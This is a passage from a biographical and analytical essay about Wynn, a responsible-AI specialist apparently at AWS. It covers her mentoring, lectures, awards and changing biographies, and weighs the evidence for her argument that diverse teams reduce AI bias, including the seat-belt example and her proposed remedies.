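Wynn also hosted Inclusion Forums and Inclusive Leader Summits for the company. Besides the Inclusion Ambassador Award, she received an "ID&E Technologist of the Year" award (inclusion, diversity and equity), according to the 1 Billion Followers Summit, a conference for online content creators. That award apparently also came from AWS. The awards suggest that people at the company valued this work. None of her biographies gives the number of members in either group or any change in hiring, promotion or pay that followed.

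### Mentoring, teaching and public roles

Wynn has mentored students at Spelman College, at Tulane University and through the Global Mentorship Initiative, a nonprofit that pairs students with working professionals. The only figure available is the "dozens" of mentees in her NCWIT profile. Her mentoring at Tulane has the best evidence because the university has its own page about her, although the biography there covers her job and community service but not the mentoring.

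Her author page at the World Economic Forum lists guest lectures on responsible AI at Morehouse College and Bowie State University, both historically Black institutions, and at Stanford's design institute. She also taught high school students at Data Science Camp. The list has no dates, course names or class sizes. A guest lecturer usually teaches a single class, so these entries don't show a lasting teaching role. The one exception may be a "School of Continuing Studies", where the page lists her as a repeat lecturer, but it's unclear which university the school belongs to.

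Many of her talks have been for women in technology, at events such as Women in CyberSecurity and Young Women in AI. The most prestigious talk listed is one at the United Nations in 2020, which RVATech describes as a presentation on women's empowerment and gender equality at the 75th session of the General Assembly. She more likely spoke at one of the many events that organisations hold around the Assembly, since governments do most of the speaking in the Assembly itself. The claim is based on her biographies, which don't name the organiser.

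The National Urban League, an American civil rights organisation, has a speaker page for Wynn on its conference website. The user name on the page ends in 24, which suggests it is for the 2024 conference. NCWIT's page is a general profile of her and does not mention a talk.

Her board work has moved towards AI. Her older GenWNow biography lists her as a board member of Changing Destinations: Journey to Excellence. The more recent GenWNow text lists, without dates, her places on the advisory boards of the University of St. Thomas Institute for AI for the Common Good and the AI centre of Jobs for the Future, a nonprofit that works on education and employment.

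Wynn's role on the AWS Health Equity Initiative Review Committee was inside AWS, since the initiative was a company programme that gave cloud credits and technical help to organisations working on unequal health care. The biography published with Screaming in the Cloud incorrectly lists the committee among her "non-profit boards".

### Her argument for diverse teams

In her 2021 talk for DataEthics4All, Wynn said responsible AI is as much a problem of inclusion, diversity and equity as of technology. She gave her fullest explanation on Screaming in the Cloud.

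Wynn began with people's biases, which she said everyone has because everyone relies on mental shortcuts to cope with the amount of information they take in. Those shortcuts come from a person's background, schooling and experience, and developers bring them to work. Developers decide which data to collect, which facts about a person the model should use, and what counts as a good result, and they can make any of these choices badly without noticing.

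Data can also be biased even when every developer is careful, because data reflect how institutions treated people in the past. Wynn mentioned companies that had unfairly valued the homes of people of colour. A model trained on such valuations will tend to repeat them. The same technology can also help to find old discrimination. Essence reports that the estate agency John L. Scott uses AWS machine learning to find and remove racial restrictions in property deeds. American courts stopped enforcing these clauses in 1948, but many old deeds still contain them.

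Wynn said that teams miss both kinds of bias when they "don't have enough of the right perspectives in the room". She therefore wanted companies to involve a wider range of people, including "the outliers", whom a product designed for the average customer may not suit. These people could also question whether AI was the right way to solve the problem.

Research supports some of these steps better than others. Wynn cited a study from around 2019 by AI Now, a New York research institute. She probably meant *Discriminating Systems* by West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019), which argued that biased AI and the lack of diversity in the AI workforce are closely linked. But the report reviewed existing research and did not test whether more diverse teams build fairer systems.

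Cowgill and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing this in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* About 400 AI engineers each built a model to predict people's maths scores. The researchers randomly gave some engineers better training data than others. Most of the bias in the predictions came from biased data, which supports Wynn's second step. The study found no evidence that women or engineers from minority groups wrote less biased code.

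However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so combining models from different groups improved the predictions. Suppose two men's models both predict a student's score 20 points too high, and a woman's model predicts it 10 points too low. Averaging the two men's predictions leaves an error of 20 points, while averaging one man's with the woman's reduces it to 5. This gives some support to mixed teams, but it doesn't show that a company can fix its bias by hiring one person from the missing group.

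The experiment did not test the part of Wynn's argument that seems most plausible, which concerns the problems a team takes on and whom it remembers to test for. Each engineer worked alone on a problem the researchers had chosen. Wynn's view fits the well-known case of Joy Buolamwini, who began auditing face analysis software after a program failed to detect her dark-skinned face.

But Buolamwini was an outsider to the companies that improved their software after her audits. A company can therefore make a product fairer by testing it properly, even if it hasn't changed who builds it. Diverse teams may make it more likely that someone asks for the test. It is still unclear whether they do so reliably and how much difference it makes to finished products.

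### The seat-belt example

The Essence article opens with seat belts, which Wynn used to show the value of inclusion. According to the article, designers in the 1950s made modern belts to fit men, who did most of the driving, and women suffered more serious injuries as a result. Car makers did not begin testing with women's typical proportions until "this year" (2022).

Volvo did introduce the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the difference in injuries is also real. *Vulnerability of Female Drivers Involved in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Bose et al., 2011) found that belted women had 47% higher odds of severe injury than belted men in comparable American crashes. That doesn't mean the belt caused the whole gap, because seats, airbags and differences between bodies also matter.

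The claim about 2022 is wrong as written. That year a team at Sweden's national road and transport research institute, led by Astrid Linder, presented a crash-test dummy modelled on an average woman. The dummy was built for research on rear-end collisions, and car makers had not generally adopted it. American regulators had been using a female dummy since the early 2000s, though it represented a very small woman, about 1.5 metres tall. The mistake may be the magazine's, since the article does not quote Wynn on these details.

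The corrected story still supports Wynn's argument, because for decades engineers tested cars mainly with dummies based on men and knew less about how to protect everyone else. But the story is better evidence for testing products on everyone who will use them than for changing who designs them. A team of men could have built an average female dummy in 1970 if someone had asked for one, though a woman led the team that eventually built it.

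### Her remedies

In an October 2023 article for the World Economic Forum, *Towards responsible AI*, Wynn proposed, among other remedies, including diverse perspectives in product development from the start. She acknowledged that the workforce's lack of diversity made this difficult. By her figures, women held 26% of data and AI jobs, while 4.2% of data scientists were Black and 6.9% were Hispanic or Latino. The figures for Black and Hispanic or Latino data scientists appear to be for the United States, where each group's share of all workers is about three times as large.

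So few data scientists come from underrepresented groups that even a fair employer would often end up without a mixed team. If a company picked ten data scientists at random from a workforce that was 4.2% Black, there would be a 65% chance that none of them was Black. If the workforce was 26% women, the chance of picking no women would be only about 5%.

Wynn's short-term answer was to ask a company's employee resource groups (affinity groups) to comment on products at several stages of development. This is cheap and quick, and could catch an obvious failure, such as a camera that can't detect a dark-skinned face. It would be much less useful for finding a small difference in error rates, because that takes a large test. Employees of a technology company are also likely to be better paid and more at ease with software than many of the people who will use the product. And unless managers count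 the reviews as part of the job, members of these groups would have extra work that their colleagues don't.

In the longer term, she wanted to bring more people into the field through education. As examples, she cited AWS's AI and ML Scholarship and its free AI curriculum for historically Black colleges, other minority-serving institutions, and community colleges. The article has no figures for how many students these programs had reached or how many later found work in AI.

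She also recommended training developers and data scientists to recognise their own biases, and planning before launch. A company should write personas, which are short descriptions of typical users, and identify the people its system will affect most. It should then ask whether its data represent them, how they can report problems, and how it would withdraw a faulty system. However, a team may overlook or misdescribe users unlike anyone its members know, such as blind customers, so personas work best when they are based on interviews with real users.

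Wynn wrote that it was unclear when, "if ever", companies could completely remove bias from generative AI, and she called for more research.

### Awards and authorship

Wynn's recent biographies mention three main honours from 2023. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, confirms that she won the Responsibility & Ethics of AI prize in its Women in AI Awards. The public nominated candidates, and a VentureBeat committee chose the winners for their commitment to the industry, their work on inclusion and their influence. VentureBeat's description of Wynn repeats a sentence from her own speaker biography, so the announcement adds little independent evidence of her achievements. In her acceptance speech, she said she hoped that girls, especially Black girls, would see her as an example of what was possible for them.

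The second honour is a place on the list of "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics". Mia Shah-Dand started the list in 2018, partly because conference organisers kept saying that they knew no qualified women. Its publisher, Women in AI Ethics, announced the 2023 list on 12 December 2022. Wynn's biographies say that she was named in 2023, which may mean either the 2023 list or the following edition.

Women in AI Ethics' published criteria for the 2025 edition of its unranked list required candidates to focus on AI ethics and promote diversity, and gave priority to people from underrepresented groups. A committee chose from the nominations. The organisation looks for 100 new names each year, and it acknowledged in its *5 Year Impact Report* (2024) that such lists are prone to self-selection bias. Wynn's place on the list is good evidence that she was active and known in the field, but it can't show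 how she compares with women who never entered.

According to her biographies, Business Insider also named her one of the top 100 people in AI and one of the top 15 in enterprise AI (AI for large organisations). These are probably one honour, with the 15 being a category within the 100. Nickels (2023), in *Professor Rachel Thomas*, an announcement about another person on the list, explained that it recognised both people who advance AI and people who try to make sure it develops responsibly. The evidence for Wynn's own place on the list comes from her biographies. All three of her honours reflect the judgement of editors or a committee about her reputation and influence, and none involved testing whether her customers' systems had become fairer.

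It is unclear what Wynn has written apart from articles. NCWIT calls her an "author", the newer GenWNow biography a "published author", and the 1 Billion Followers Summit a "bestselling author". None gives a title, and web searches did not identify a book. Her biographies from 2020 to 2022 do not call her an author, so any book probably came out in 2023 or later. She may have contributed a chapter to a multi-author book, which would be harder to find under her name.

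### Changes in her biographies

Wynn's biographies from 2020 and 2021 named her affinity groups and described her AI job as a way to combine technology with the "passion projects" in diversity, equity and inclusion that she had previously pursued separately. Her biography on Screaming in the Cloud in late 2022 left out the groups and mentioned only "driving inclusion, diversity & equity initiatives" as part of her experience. MIT Technology Review used the same phrase in 2023.

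The phrase is missing from several more recent biographies, including those from the National Urban League, the ASU+GSV Summit and Ragan Training, which still mention her mentoring, her volunteering and her lectures on "inclusive technology". The podcast The Road to Accountable AI still used the older wording in June 2024, probably around the time of the Urban League conference, so the change did not happen all at once.

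No source explains the change. Wynn discussed diversity and human bias at length in that podcast, and in December 2025 she was still warning companies about products that overlook whole groups of people, so the change doesn't show that her views shifted.
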